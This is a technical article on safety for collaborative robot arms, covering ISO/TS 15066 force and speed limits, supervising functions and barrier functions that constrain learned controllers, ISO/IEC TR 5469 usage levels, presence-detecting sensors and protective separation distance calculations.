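To check a task, an integrator lets the arm hit a measuring device. The device contains a spring about as stiff as the body part and a layer of soft material in place of the flesh. To imitate a trapped hand, the integrator fixes the device to the table. A free hand is harder to imitate. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the device for this transient contact weighed 5.3 kg, nearly nine times the 0.6 kg that ISO/TS 15066 assigns to a hand.

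Some arms also estimate the contact force themselves. Software calculates the torque each joint should need for the current movement and load, then subtracts it from the torque measured by sensors in the joints or estimated from the motor current. Any difference above a threshold indicates contact, and the arm stops or backs away.

This reaction limits how long the arm keeps pressing but does much less to reduce the force of the initial impact. In the spring model, the force peaks after (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds, about 4 milliseconds for the free hand and 20 milliseconds for the trapped one. An arm that decelerates at 5 metres per second squared loses only 0.02 metres per second in 4 milliseconds. When Svarny and colleagues lowered the external torque limit on a KUKA LBR iiwa from 30 to 10 newton metres, the impact force fell by only about 5% on average. To soften the initial impact, an integrator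 has to reduce the speed or the moving mass, or add padding.

### Disputes over mass and clamping

Svarny and colleagues made 934 measurements with the UR10e and the KUKA. Each arm moved straight down onto a device fixed to a table, at 0.20 to 0.40 metres per second and at various heights and distances from the base. At a given speed, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 predicts the same force everywhere, but the measured force varied by more than 100% across the workspace. It was highest near the base and at low heights.

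At 0.3 metres per second and 0.14 metres above the level of the base, the equation fitted to the UR10e's results gives a force of about 450 N at a distance of 0.61 metres and 270 N at 0.89 metres. The ISO formula gives 318 N at both distances, which is dangerously low at 0.61 metres and high enough at 0.89 metres to make the limit stricter than necessary.

A likely cause is the effective mass. Half the moving mass plus the load is a single number, whereas the mass that a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. A more exact expression is

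m_u = 1/(uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

where u is the direction of the blow, J is the Jacobian and M is a matrix that describes how hard the joints are to accelerate. Zanella and colleagues explain that the simple rule makes the speed limit too low where it overestimates this mass, and unsafe where it underestimates it.

A more accurate estimate of the arm's mass does not solve the problem, though. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested four arms against a fixed device that represented a trapped hand, with a limit of 280 N. For an arm from Franka Emika, the simple rule gave a mass of 5.5 kg and a speed of 0.40 metres per second, and the measured forces at two positions were 289 and 228 N. The exact expression gave 2.9 kg and therefore a higher speed, 0.55 metres per second, and the forces rose to 413 and 347 N. With the simple rule, the force from a Techman TM5 reached 427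 N at only 0.28 metres per second. All these speeds were already about 8% below what the formula allows. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that a usable model would also need to include how quickly each arm detects contact and brakes, which manufacturers rarely publish.

Their finding that the formula overestimates forces on the back is less convincing, because the speeds listed for most of those tests are the same as for the hand, although the limits for the back would permit higher speeds.

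Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose changing the arm's effective mass instead of estimating it. In their simulations, a controller makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, so the formula permits a higher speed. But this effect depends on the control software, so that software would presumably have to meet the required performance level as well.

Another dispute concerns what counts as transient contact. Kirschner and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 defines it in one place by whether the body part can recoil, and in another also by how briefly the force lasts. If a robot arm hits a hand lying on a table and springs back at once, the contact counts as quasi-static because the hand could not recoil, but also as transient because the force was brief.

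The choice has a large effect on speed. For the UR10e and a trapped hand, the formula allows 0.13 metres per second. Svarny and colleagues found that this arm bounced back on contact, so they argue that the transient limit of 280 N applies. Under that limit, their measurements allow 0.36 metres per second at a favourable position, almost three times as fast. The KUKA did not bounce back in the same way and would have to keep to 140 N.

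An even more lenient reading treats the brief contact as transient and also uses the hand's own mass of 0.6 kg, as if the hand were free to move. Kirschner and colleagues calculated speeds of about 1.25 metres per second on this basis, but did not test them because they expected forces above the 500 N their device could withstand. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as an immovable mass. They also say that the 2025 edition kept the methods for both types of contact unchanged, so it may not have settled the question.

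It is also unclear how contact area affects the force limits. Zanella and colleagues argue that the limits assume an area of at most 1 square centimetre, and that an integrator could therefore raise them in proportion for a broader contact. IBF Solutions says the pressure limits are the ones that matter for sharp edges and the force limits for broad contact, which seems to rule out such an increase. The cautious course is to stay within both the pressure limits and the unadjusted force limits.

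Because so much is uncertain, both groups of experimenters recommend measuring each installation, but this takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find an acceptable speed for one position and one body part, and estimate 5.2 hours for three positions and two body parts. The integrator must repeat the measurements after every change to the installation.

Fitting a map of forces to a few measurements can shorten this. Svarny and colleagues needed measurements at only 27 combinations of position and speed for each arm. Their equations underestimated the force by at most 3.7% for the UR10e and 9.3% for the KUKA, and the researchers suggest adding 10% to every prediction. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a similar check, where 60 measured impacts at 0.4 metres per second confirmed that the force estimates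 erred on the safe side.

Svarny and colleagues warn that their maps do not carry over to other robots, directions or points of contact. An arm that repeats a written program may have only a few points of contact to test, but a learned controller can bring the elbow down on a table edge where nobody thought to measure the force.

### What force limits miss

A force that is harmless from a padded surface can pierce skin if the arm holds something sharp. A corner with an area of 0.1 cm² pressing with 140 N exerts a pressure of 1,400 N/cm², while the highest average pressure the 40 men in the pain study could bear was 529 N/cm². Kirschner and colleagues report that ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and that, under it, integrators should avoid sharp contact altogether. The arm's sensors cannot distinguish a knife from a sponge of the same weight, so someone has to control what the arm picks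 up.

A blow within the limits can still lead to clamping. After the 12 kg arm strikes a free hand at 1.35 metres per second, the two are moving together at about 1.29 metres per second when the force peaks. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, the arm needs another 0.19 metres to stop. If a fixture is within that distance behind the hand, the arm will crush the hand against it. Stopping the arm can also leave the hand trapped, because the brakes hold the arm in place. Part 1 of the ISO standard has a section on moving an arm without drive power, which a colleague may need to do to free someone.

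The head needs much lower limits. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's table gives 130 N for the skull and 65 N for the face. If these figures are not doubled, the formula allows the 12 kg arm about 0.19 metres per second against the skull and 0.13 against the face, which is too slow for many tasks. Integrators therefore have good reason to keep the arm away from head height, as the user who asked about 250 mm/s had done, but this protects the head only if nobody bends down.

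The formula also uses the relative speed of the arm and the person. If a worker reaches towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second, the arm can move at no more than 0.85 metres per second to stay within the 1.35 allowed for a free hand. Encoders do not measure the worker's speed, so the integrator has to allow for it in advance.

Force estimates become unreliable near a singular position, where the arm loses the ability to move in some direction. A fully straightened arm, for example, cannot reach further outwards. When something pushes back along its length, the force passes almost straight through the joints and hardly turns them.

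In the two-link arm from before, with links of 0.5 metres, a push on the tip towards the base produces no torque at the base joint, and its lever arm at the elbow is 0.5 sin(q₂/2) metres. A torque limit of 10 newton metres therefore trips at about 28 N when the elbow is bent by 90 degrees, but at about 230 N when it is bent by only 10 degrees, which is well above the limit for a trapped hand. The effective mass in that direction also grows without bound as the arm straightens, which the simple rule leaves out. Under ISO/TS 15066, integrators are to avoid contact near these positions, and a safety controller can help by limiting the joint angles so that the elbow always stays bent.

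## Keeping a learned controller inside fixed limits

The position, speed and force limits described so far act mainly on the arm's measured movement, stopping the arm after it has exceeded a limit. If a written program keeps triggering these stops, the integrator corrects the program, but a learned controller may go on triggering them at unpredictable moments. Engineers therefore often add a supervising function, a conventional check on each command before the drives carry it out.

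### From the learned controller to the drives

Suppose a learned controller is steering a gripper that is 0.2 metres from the boundary in front of a wall. It uses a camera image and the joint angles to calculate the next movement, which is 30 millimetres towards the wall and 15 millimetres along it in 50 milliseconds. That is 0.6 metres per second towards the wall and 0.3 metres per second along it.

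The supervising function receives this command first. It uses the encoder readings to calculate the distance to the boundary, and then calculates the highest permitted speed towards the wall, which is 0.4 metres per second in this example. Because the command exceeds this limit, the function blocks or changes it. The robot controller converts the result into joint speeds for the drives. Meanwhile, the safety controller checks the measured position and speed, and stops the arm if an unsafe command gets past the supervising function.

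Many learned controllers calculate several movements at once. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested a supervising function on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On their real arm, the model calculated a batch of 16 movements ten times a second. The supervising function adjusted the arm's motion 150 times a second, so it could respond to an obstacle that appeared after the model had calculated its batch.

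A supervising function on an ordinary computer can prevent needless stops, but the safety controller must still protect people. Universal Robots' *General Warnings and Cautions* for its AI Accelerator, an add-on for running AI with the company's arms, likewise tells integrators to protect people through the robot's safety configuration, a risk assessment and Part 2 of ISO 10218.

### Stopping, clipping or switching

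The simplest response to a forbidden command is to stop the arm. This requires no knowledge of the task, but someone may have to restart the work. *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020) describes a milder response for an arm that learned by trial and error. If a command broke a safety constraint, the arm skipped it and stayed where it was for that time step. Only excessive contact force ended the run. The researchers added this safeguard because a full emergency stop interrupted training until a person reactivated the robot.

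Clipping replaces the command with the nearest permitted one. In the wall example, the supervising function could cut the speed towards the wall from 0.6 to 0.4 metres per second and leave the speed along the wall at 0.3, but the gripper would then move in a different direction from the one commanded. It could instead multiply both speeds by two thirds, to 0.4 and 0.2, so that the gripper follows its original path more slowly. In experiments, this choice greatly affects whether the learned controller still completes its task.

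The supervising function can also switch to a simpler backup controller. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the backup brakes the arm along its intended path. At every update, the software plans a short stretch of the intended movement followed by a braking movement, and checks whether the whole sequence is safe. If it is, the arm carries out the intended stretch; otherwise, it carries out the braking movement from the last sequence that passed. An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a checked way to stop, even if the next command is unsafe.

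A backup controller can be trained to dodge obstacles as well as brake. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) used trial and error to train a backup that provides an alternative movement when the estimated risk of a collision is too high. This could prevent collisions that would happen even if the arm stood still, but a learned backup is about as hard to verify as the controller it replaces.

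### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives general guidance on AI in safety-related systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The certification company Nemko notes that the report sets no mandatory requirements. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to follow. Its part on application examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

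TR 5469 describes a backup function and a supervision function. The supervision function, which contains no AI, calculates a range of acceptable outputs for the current situation and confines the AI's output to that range, while restricting safe behaviour as little as possible. The backup function takes over when a monitor triggers the switch. This monitor may itself use AI, in which case the designer has to justify the claim that the monitor is independent enough of the main system.

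The report also sorts uses of AI into levels according to their effect on safety functions. The arm examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the report:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A neural network finds people in camera images and triggers a protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network analyses brake signals for wear and reports the result for diagnosis |
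| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learning tool calculates the force threshold at which a conventional function will stop the arm |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that does not decide automatically | A learning tool sets the threshold for a warning light that tells technicians to inspect a brake |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller repeatedly drives the arm to the edge of its zone |
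| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer grades photographs of finished parts |

Level D requires enough segregation and behavioural control that the AI has no effect on the safety function. TR 5469's examples of segregation are a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access, and a hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. On an arm, the learned controller must not be able to change the safety controller's settings, overwrite its memory, delay its calculations or overload its power supply. This is easier to show when the two controllers run on separate hardware.

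A learned controller can affect the safety function through the arm, even if it runs on its own computer. Every time it drives the arm across a boundary, the safety controller has to stop the arm. An AI that raises or lowers the rate of these stops, called the demand rate, is the report's example of level C.

The demand rate matters because no safety function works every time. Suppose a stop fails once in 100,000 calls. With one call a day, it would fail about once in 274 years on average, but with 100 calls a day, about once in 2.7 years. Frequent calls can also undermine a Category 2 design. If a learned controller triggered a stop every minute, the stop function would normally have to be tested every 0.6 seconds.

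Level C also includes AI that reduces risk but is not essential to safety. For example, a learned detector might slow the arm before a worker reaches the area where a scanner would stop it. If the detector fails, the scanner still works but has to stop the arm more often.

At level D, existing functional safety standards are sufficient, and the AI may keep learning while it operates. At level C, its training must be complete before use, and further requirements depend on how far existing standards can cover the AI technology. A learned controller that moves an arm directly usually seems to belong at level C, so one that keeps learning on the factory floor is a poor fit for that level.

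An integrator might argue for level D if a supervising function kept the arm so far from its limits that the safety controller hardly ever had to act, but that argument would depend on the supervising function's reliability. Training can also lower the demand rate. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a tenfold reduction in safety interventions, to around 0.25%, for a simulated arm reaching for targets near a person. One of the paper's two methods achieved this with no loss of performance.

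### Barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a boundary into a speed limit that becomes stricter as the arm approaches. In the simplest case, the arm moves straight towards a wall at speed v and is a distance d from the boundary. Let h = d, so that the arm is on the safe side as long as h is not negative. The supervising function permits only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. Since the distance shrinks at speed v, ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes

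v ≤ αd

With α = 2 per second and d = 0.2 metres, the arm may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second, the limit in the earlier example. The limit falls to 0.2 metres per second at 0.1 metres and 0.02 metres per second at 0.01 metres. An arm that always moves at the limit is 0.2e^(−2t) metres from the boundary after t seconds. It is 27 millimetres away after one second and less than 4 millimetres away after two, and in this ideal model it never reaches the boundary. The rule does not restrict movement away from the wall.

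A real arm has many points that could hit something. The supervising function applies the condition to each point and looks for the joint speeds that satisfy all the conditions and are closest to the learned controller's command. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. In a timing test with 679 points on the arm and a held object, Wilkinson and colleagues solved the problem in about 1.4 milliseconds. To handle irregular clutter, they replaced the simple distance with a smooth function that is zero on the surface of obstacles and positive in free space.

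The rule v ≤ αd assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. To stay at the speed limit as the distance shrinks, the arm has to decelerate at α²d. In the example this is 0.8 metres per second squared, well within the 5 used in the earlier stopping calculations. If the designer chose α = 10 per second, the rule would permit 2 metres per second at the same distance and require a deceleration of 20. An arm that can decelerate at only 5 needs 0.4 metres to stop from that speed, so it would cross the boundary.

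Slow response causes a similar error. Suppose the arm closes the gap between its actual and commanded speed gradually, covering about 63% of it in a time τ. If the arm starts at the speed limit αd and the supervising function keeps commanding αd, the arm will overshoot the boundary whenever 4ατ is greater than 1. To avoid this, τ can be at most 0.125 seconds for α = 2 per second, and at most 0.025 seconds for α = 10 per second. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on the drives following the commanded speeds closely enough.

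A designer can account for inertia by including the stopping margin in the barrier function:

h = d − vt − v²/(2a)

With the earlier reaction time t of 0.02 seconds and deceleration a of 5 metres per second squared, h stays positive at a distance of 0.2 metres for speeds up to about 1.3 metres per second. At that distance, the simple rule with α = 2 allows less than a third of the speed from which the arm could still brake in time.

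TR 5469 recommends barrier functions for systems with inertia because a fixed limit on the output does not account for how slowly the system responds. It notes that the resulting safe regions are typically conservative, and suggests using the barrier to trigger a switch to a conventional backup.

### Experiments on learned controllers

An arm that never moves causes no collisions, so an experiment has to measure task success as well as safety. In a test of lifting a bag without spilling its contents, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) counts a safe trial as a stall if the robot does not lift the bag.

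Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested learned controllers on a real seven-joint Franka arm. In one task, the arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person removed green ones. In others, it took blocks from a person's moving hand or put a fork with food into the mouth of a printed face. Their supervising function slowed or stopped the arm along its intended path.

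Wilkinson and colleagues used a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, in which an arm handles household objects among obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added moving obstacles to the same benchmark. Both groups applied barrier functions to π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The main results were these (the last row averages four groups of tasks):

| Experiment | Measure of unsafe behaviour | Unsafe, without and with supervision | Task success, without and with supervision |
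|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, real arm | Share of time steps that violated a safety constraint | 56% → 0% | 79% → 80% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | Share of trials with a collision | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |
| Park and colleagues, simulation with moving obstacles | Share of trials with a collision | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |

The first row uses a stricter measure of danger than the others. Römer and colleagues counted a violation in the sorting task whenever the arm was moving and the person could have reached it before it stopped, so the 56% figure does not mean that the arm hit people more than half the time.

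They also compared braking along the path with a barrier function that pushed the arm away from the person. In the sorting task, with 30 trials of each method, the arm succeeded 80% of the time with braking and 43% with the barrier function. In three simulated tasks with a moving sphere, the average success rates were 69% with braking and 4% with the barrier function. Without supervision, the learned controller succeeded in 91% of the simulated trials. Translating its commands into joint movements, with no safety interventions, reduced that to 70%, so the translation caused most of the drop from 91% to 69%.

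Römer and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The people who demonstrated the tasks did not dodge obstacles, so a diverted arm soon reaches positions that never occurred in training, and the learned controller often cannot recover. Braking keeps the arm on a path like those in the training data. They also left speed out of the controller's inputs, so that moving slowly would not produce inputs unlike those in training.

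An arm that is only allowed to brake along its path will wait indefinitely in front of an obstacle that does not move, such as a misplaced box. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. A barrier function may find a way around the box, which helps explain why supervision raised the overall success rate in Wilkinson and colleagues' cluttered scenes, where an uncontrolled collision could end the attempt.

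Results varied widely between groups of tasks. The success rate rose from 40% to 53% in tasks with several steps, but fell from 50% to 39% in tasks that varied the object to pick up. In some failures, the supervising function had pushed the arm off its path, and the model then kept trying to grasp an object it was not allowed to touch.

Wilkinson and colleagues also tested an earlier barrier method that protects only the end effector. It allowed collisions in 27% of trials, three times as many as their own method, but completed 68% of tasks. The two methods succeeded without a collision in almost the same share of trials, 54% for the earlier method and 52% for theirs. Their stricter method therefore mainly turned successful trials with a collision into failed trials without one. This is a good tradeoff for an arm near people, but it may not be for one handling cardboard boxes.

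At Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues studied a simulated arm trained by trial and error for the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi. The arm had to carry a workpiece to a target while a worker entered its space in different ways. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a "safety envelope" of protective measures around the learned controller. The researchers derived these measures from a systematic list of risks in AI systems.

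Each measure increased the share of 10,000 simulated scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. But the arm completed fewer tasks, because the envelope sometimes intervened when the learned controller would have finished safely. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no percentages for the loss or for the gain in safety. The project supports the general approach but doesn't show how much protection it would give on a factory floor.

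### Tight limits and dangerous stops

Limits can be so tight that the learned controller no longer does anything useful. TR 5469 warns that simple output limits may make the AI's behaviour mimic the limiter. If an integrator writes a path for the arm and lets the learned controller deviate from it by no more than 2 millimetres, the arm will follow that path almost regardless of what the controller calculates. An integrator could test for this by sending random commands through the limiter in place of the learned controller's. If the arm performs nearly as well, the learned controller is adding complexity but little benefit.

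Training the learned controller with the limits already in place might avoid some of this loss, because it could learn which movements the supervising function permits. This is straightforward when the controller learns by trial and error in simulation, but harder when it learns from recorded demonstrations, because few demonstrators worked under such limits.

Stopping a robot arm can be dangerous. A welding torch that stays lit will burn through the workpiece if the arm halts, and a tilted ladle keeps pouring. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define in advance approved ways to end each action, then interrupt the robot at random moments and compare its behaviour with the plan.

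In the feeding task, if the arm stops with the fork in someone's mouth, the person can still get hurt by turning their head. The proof that an arm always has a safe way to brake assumes that a fully stopped arm is safe, which is reasonable for an empty gripper in open space but not here. A backup controller could withdraw the fork slowly, but the integrator would then have to show that this movement is safe from every position in which the backup might take over.

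### Obstacles that the supervising function does not know about

The supervising function can calculate the distance d to a fixed wall from the encoders and a stored boundary. The distance to a person or a moved box has to come from sensors, and if that distance is wrong, even a correct barrier function will give the wrong speed limit. If the arm is 0.1 metres from someone's hand but the sensors measure 0.2, the rule with α = 2 permits twice the intended speed.

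Many experiments make perception easier than it would be in a factory. Wilkinson and colleagues' simulation used noise-free perception, yet 9% of trials ended in a collision. They give three causes: obstacles that the simulated sensors never observed, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and contacts that stopped the arm from following its commanded speed. They also ran the system on a real Franka arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The arm moved a banana to a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The demonstration succeeded, but it was far too short to establish a failure rate.

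*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares supervising functions that receive the true positions of obstacles with others that infer those positions from images. Those given the true positions completed more tasks, with comparable or fewer collisions. With images, collision rates stayed high in the grabbing and wiping tasks.

A barrier function can prevent few collisions if its obstacle positions are out of date. In Park and colleagues' tests with moving obstacles, a barrier function that used only the obstacle's true starting position allowed collisions in 71% of trials, compared with 76% without supervision. Updating the positions at every step reduced the collision rate to 27%.

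The formal guarantees depend on similar assumptions. Römer and colleagues assume a maximum speed for people and objects, and a maximum error in their measured positions. *X-Safe* (2026) offers only a probabilistic guarantee, and only for surroundings that hardly change.

Some supervising functions also depend on AI. An arm has to touch the object it picks up, so the supervising function must stop treating that object as an obstacle. On their real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues used a neural network to draw a box around the target and cleared that space from the obstacle map. If a worker's hand were inside the box, the supervising function might treat the space as free.

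Park and colleagues identify the target from the internal activity of the learned controller. If no object stands out, their system treats everything as an obstacle. But if the controller heads for the wrong object, the supervising function may stop protecting that object. The barrier calculation is conventional, but which objects it treats as obstacles depends on the controller it is meant to restrain.

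## Detecting that something is near without identifying it

A sensor that monitors the arm's surroundings has to measure the distance to a nearby person, but it doesn't have to identify what it detects. The safety controller can treat every unexpected object as a person.

### Every object counts as a person

Products already work this way. MiR's *Safety functions overview* for a mobile robot lists a "Personnel detection" function. It triggers when the robot's laser scanners detect an unexpected object in the zone they monitor, whether that object is a crate or a person's leg.

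exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) defines a similar function for the ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair. The sensor has to detect "persons, body parts or hazardous objects" above a certain size in a protective zone and put the machine into a safe state. exida, a certification company, rates it at PL d with a Category 2 design. Its dangerous failure rate is 1.5 per ten million hours, or about one failure in 760 years of continuous running.

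Presence detection suits this kind of certification because the task is easy to define. A tester can place an object of a stated size in the zone and check that the output switches off, without collecting examples of every posture and type of clothing. However, the failure rate covers faults inside the sensor, not cases where it misses a finger too thin to detect or a person outside its zone.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, sets rules for how far safety devices must be from a hazard. It covers devices such as cameras that measure depth by stereo vision, which compares two views of the same scene. A safety device can therefore use cameras without having to recognise people.

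### What the sensors measure

A light curtain is a row of light beams between a transmitter post and a receiver post. Anything that blocks a beam triggers a stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, a survey of sensors for robots (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer et al., 2021), notes that sensors of this type can detect even very shiny objects, which often confuse sensors that rely on reflected light. But a light curtain detects only what is crossing it, so it can't detect a worker who has already walked through.

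A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane and times the reflections to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. Light takes about 10 billionths of a second to reach an object 1.5 metres away and return. The scanner reports an intrusion if any surface is inside the boundary the integrator has set. It continues to detect a person who stands still inside the boundary, because the measured distance is still too short.

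Small time-of-flight sensors use the same principle without the sweeping beam, and an integrator can mount them on the arm. Cheaper optical sensors measure how much light comes back, so a black sleeve appears further away than a white one at the same distance. Escaida Navarro and colleagues report that optical sensors in general have difficulty with transparent, black and shiny objects.

An ultrasonic sensor emits a sound and times its echo. The echo from an object 1.5 metres away takes about 9 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 9 millimetres. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through dust and smoke that would block a laser. Many radar sensors pick out objects by their movement, so a person standing very still is harder to detect.

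A capacitive sensor creates an electric field around a metal electrode and measures how nearby objects change it. People are large and conduct electricity fairly well, so the sensor detects them reliably, whereas small or insulating objects have much less effect. This makes the sensor slightly selective even though it can't recognise objects. However, a metal trolley still triggers it, and it may miss a plastic crate, which the arm could then hit. The survey describes sensors with electrodes 5 to 10 centimetres across that detect a person at about 30 centimetres. Capacitive sensors typically update 20 to 125 times a second, compared with more than 1,000 times for recent optical sensors. Some robot skins combine the two types so that each detects objects the other misses.

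### Fixed zones and continuous monitoring

The simplest way to apply SSM is to divide the floor into fixed zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical layout. The arm runs at full speed while the person is in the outer zone, slows down when they enter the middle zone, and stops when they enter the inner one. The safety controller needs only two yes-or-no signals from the scanner, one for the middle zone and one for the inner zone.

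A fixed zone has to be large enough for the arm's worst-case position. Suppose the tool can reach 0.8 metres from the base in any direction and must stay 1.2 metres from people while it moves. The stop zone then needs a radius of 2 metres around the base. A person standing just inside the zone's edge stops the arm even when the tool is on the far side, about 2.8 metres away.

Some scanners can switch between several stored zones. MiR's mobile robots select a zone based on their speed and state, so a slow-moving robot can use a smaller one. Because choosing too small a zone would remove protection, the switching is itself a safety function, which MiR rates at PL d.

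With continuous SSM, the safety controller repeatedly compares the distance between the person and the arm with the distance the arm needs to stop. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) describe a simple intermediate method that slows the arm steadily as a person moves from an outer boundary to an inner one. If the boundaries are 2.4 and 1.2 metres from the arm, the arm runs at half speed when a person is 1.8 metres away. The researchers mention more elaborate methods but say safety assessors can easily understand this one.

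Bajrami and colleagues also cite Scalera and colleagues, who found that zones that changed continuously with the arm's movement cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with static zones. The comparison assumed idealised knowledge of where the person was, so a factory would probably gain less.

### The protective separation distance

The size of the zones depends on the protective separation distance, the smallest permitted distance between person and robot at a given moment. ISO places this calculation in a mandatory annex of Part 2 of ISO 10218. The formula in ISO/TS 15066, in its simple form, is

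S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the speed of the person towards the robot and v_r is the speed of the robot towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from the moment something enters the sensing field until the arm begins to brake. T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a part of the body can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

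Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, the stopping time is 0.3 seconds and the braking distance is 0.15 metres. The last three terms add up to 0.30 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
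| Arm moves before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Arm moves while braking | S_s | 0.15 |
| Intrusion and position errors | C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.30 |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.19 |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total. A delay adds more distance here than it did for a fixed wall, because both the person and the arm keep moving. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time would add 0.26 metres, 0.16 of it from the person.

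The distance also rises steeply with the arm's speed, because a faster arm needs longer to stop and the person keeps walking during that time. If the arm brakes at the same constant rate as in the example, about 3.3 metres per second squared, the results are:

| Robot speed towards the person (m/s) | Protective separation distance (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 |
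| 2.0 | 2.22 |

Pupa and colleagues use the calculation in reverse, solving for the highest permitted robot speed at the measured distance. In the example, an arm 1 metre from the nearest person may move towards them at about 0.78 metres per second.

The formula uses only the arm's speed towards the person, so Pupa and colleagues consider it too strict to slow an arm that is moving away. Letting a retreating arm keep its speed is harder to justify with a learned controller, which may reverse the arm unexpectedly. An arm that is retreating at 0.3 metres per second and can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared could be approaching at 0.2 metres per second by the end of a 0.1-second reaction time. The integrator therefore has to use the highest speed towards the person that the arm could reach by then.

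A sensor could also measure the person's speed, which would replace the assumed 1.6 metres per second. If the person is standing still, v_h is zero and the distance in the example falls to 0.55 metres. Pupa and colleagues assume that people change speed slowly compared with robots. This may be reasonable for someone strolling past, but not for someone who suddenly reaches for a falling part.

### A much shorter distance with a fast sensor

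Escaida Navarro and colleagues use the same formula to calculate a distance of only 0.236 metres for a UR10e moving at 5 metres per second. They assume a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.05 metres. The person covers about 0.166 metres (1.6 × 0.104) while the arm reacts and stops, and the arm moves 0.02 metres before it brakes. The result leaves out the intrusion distance and the error in measuring the person's position because both depend on the sensor.

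The example correctly shows that a fast reaction saves space, but its braking distance doesn't match its other figures. An arm that slows evenly from 5 metres per second to a stop in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 metres, which makes the total about 0.44 metres.

The 4 milliseconds also cover only two cycles of the robot's control loop. A capacitive skin that updates 20 times a second could take another 50 milliseconds to register a hand, and in that time the person and the arm would get 0.33 metres closer together. The required distance would then be about 0.77 metres, not counting the two missing terms. A skin with a range of 30 centimetres could not protect a person from an arm at that speed, but it might be useful on a much slower one.

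### Checking the figures against ISO 13855:2024

The speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from the general rules for positioning safeguards, and the new edition of ISO 13855 keeps it. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, the standard uses 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for the upper limbs. Its basic formula is

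S = K·T + D_DS + Z

where K is the approach speed, T is the total time until the hazard stops, D_DS is the distance a body part can reach past the safeguard before triggering it, and Z covers supplements such as measurement error. For a hazard that is itself moving, the standard adds a further distance, S_M:

S_M = v₀·T − (d/2)·t_m² + (a/2)·t²

In this formula, v₀ is the starting speed, d is the deceleration, t_m is the braking time, a is any acceleration before braking, and t is the response time of the safety control system. If the example arm does not accelerate before braking, S_M is 1 × 0.4 − 1.67 × 0.3², or 0.25 metres. This is the 0.10 metres travelled before braking plus the 0.15 metres travelled during it. If the allowances for reaching and measurement error again add up to 0.30 metres, this formula also gives 1.19 metres.

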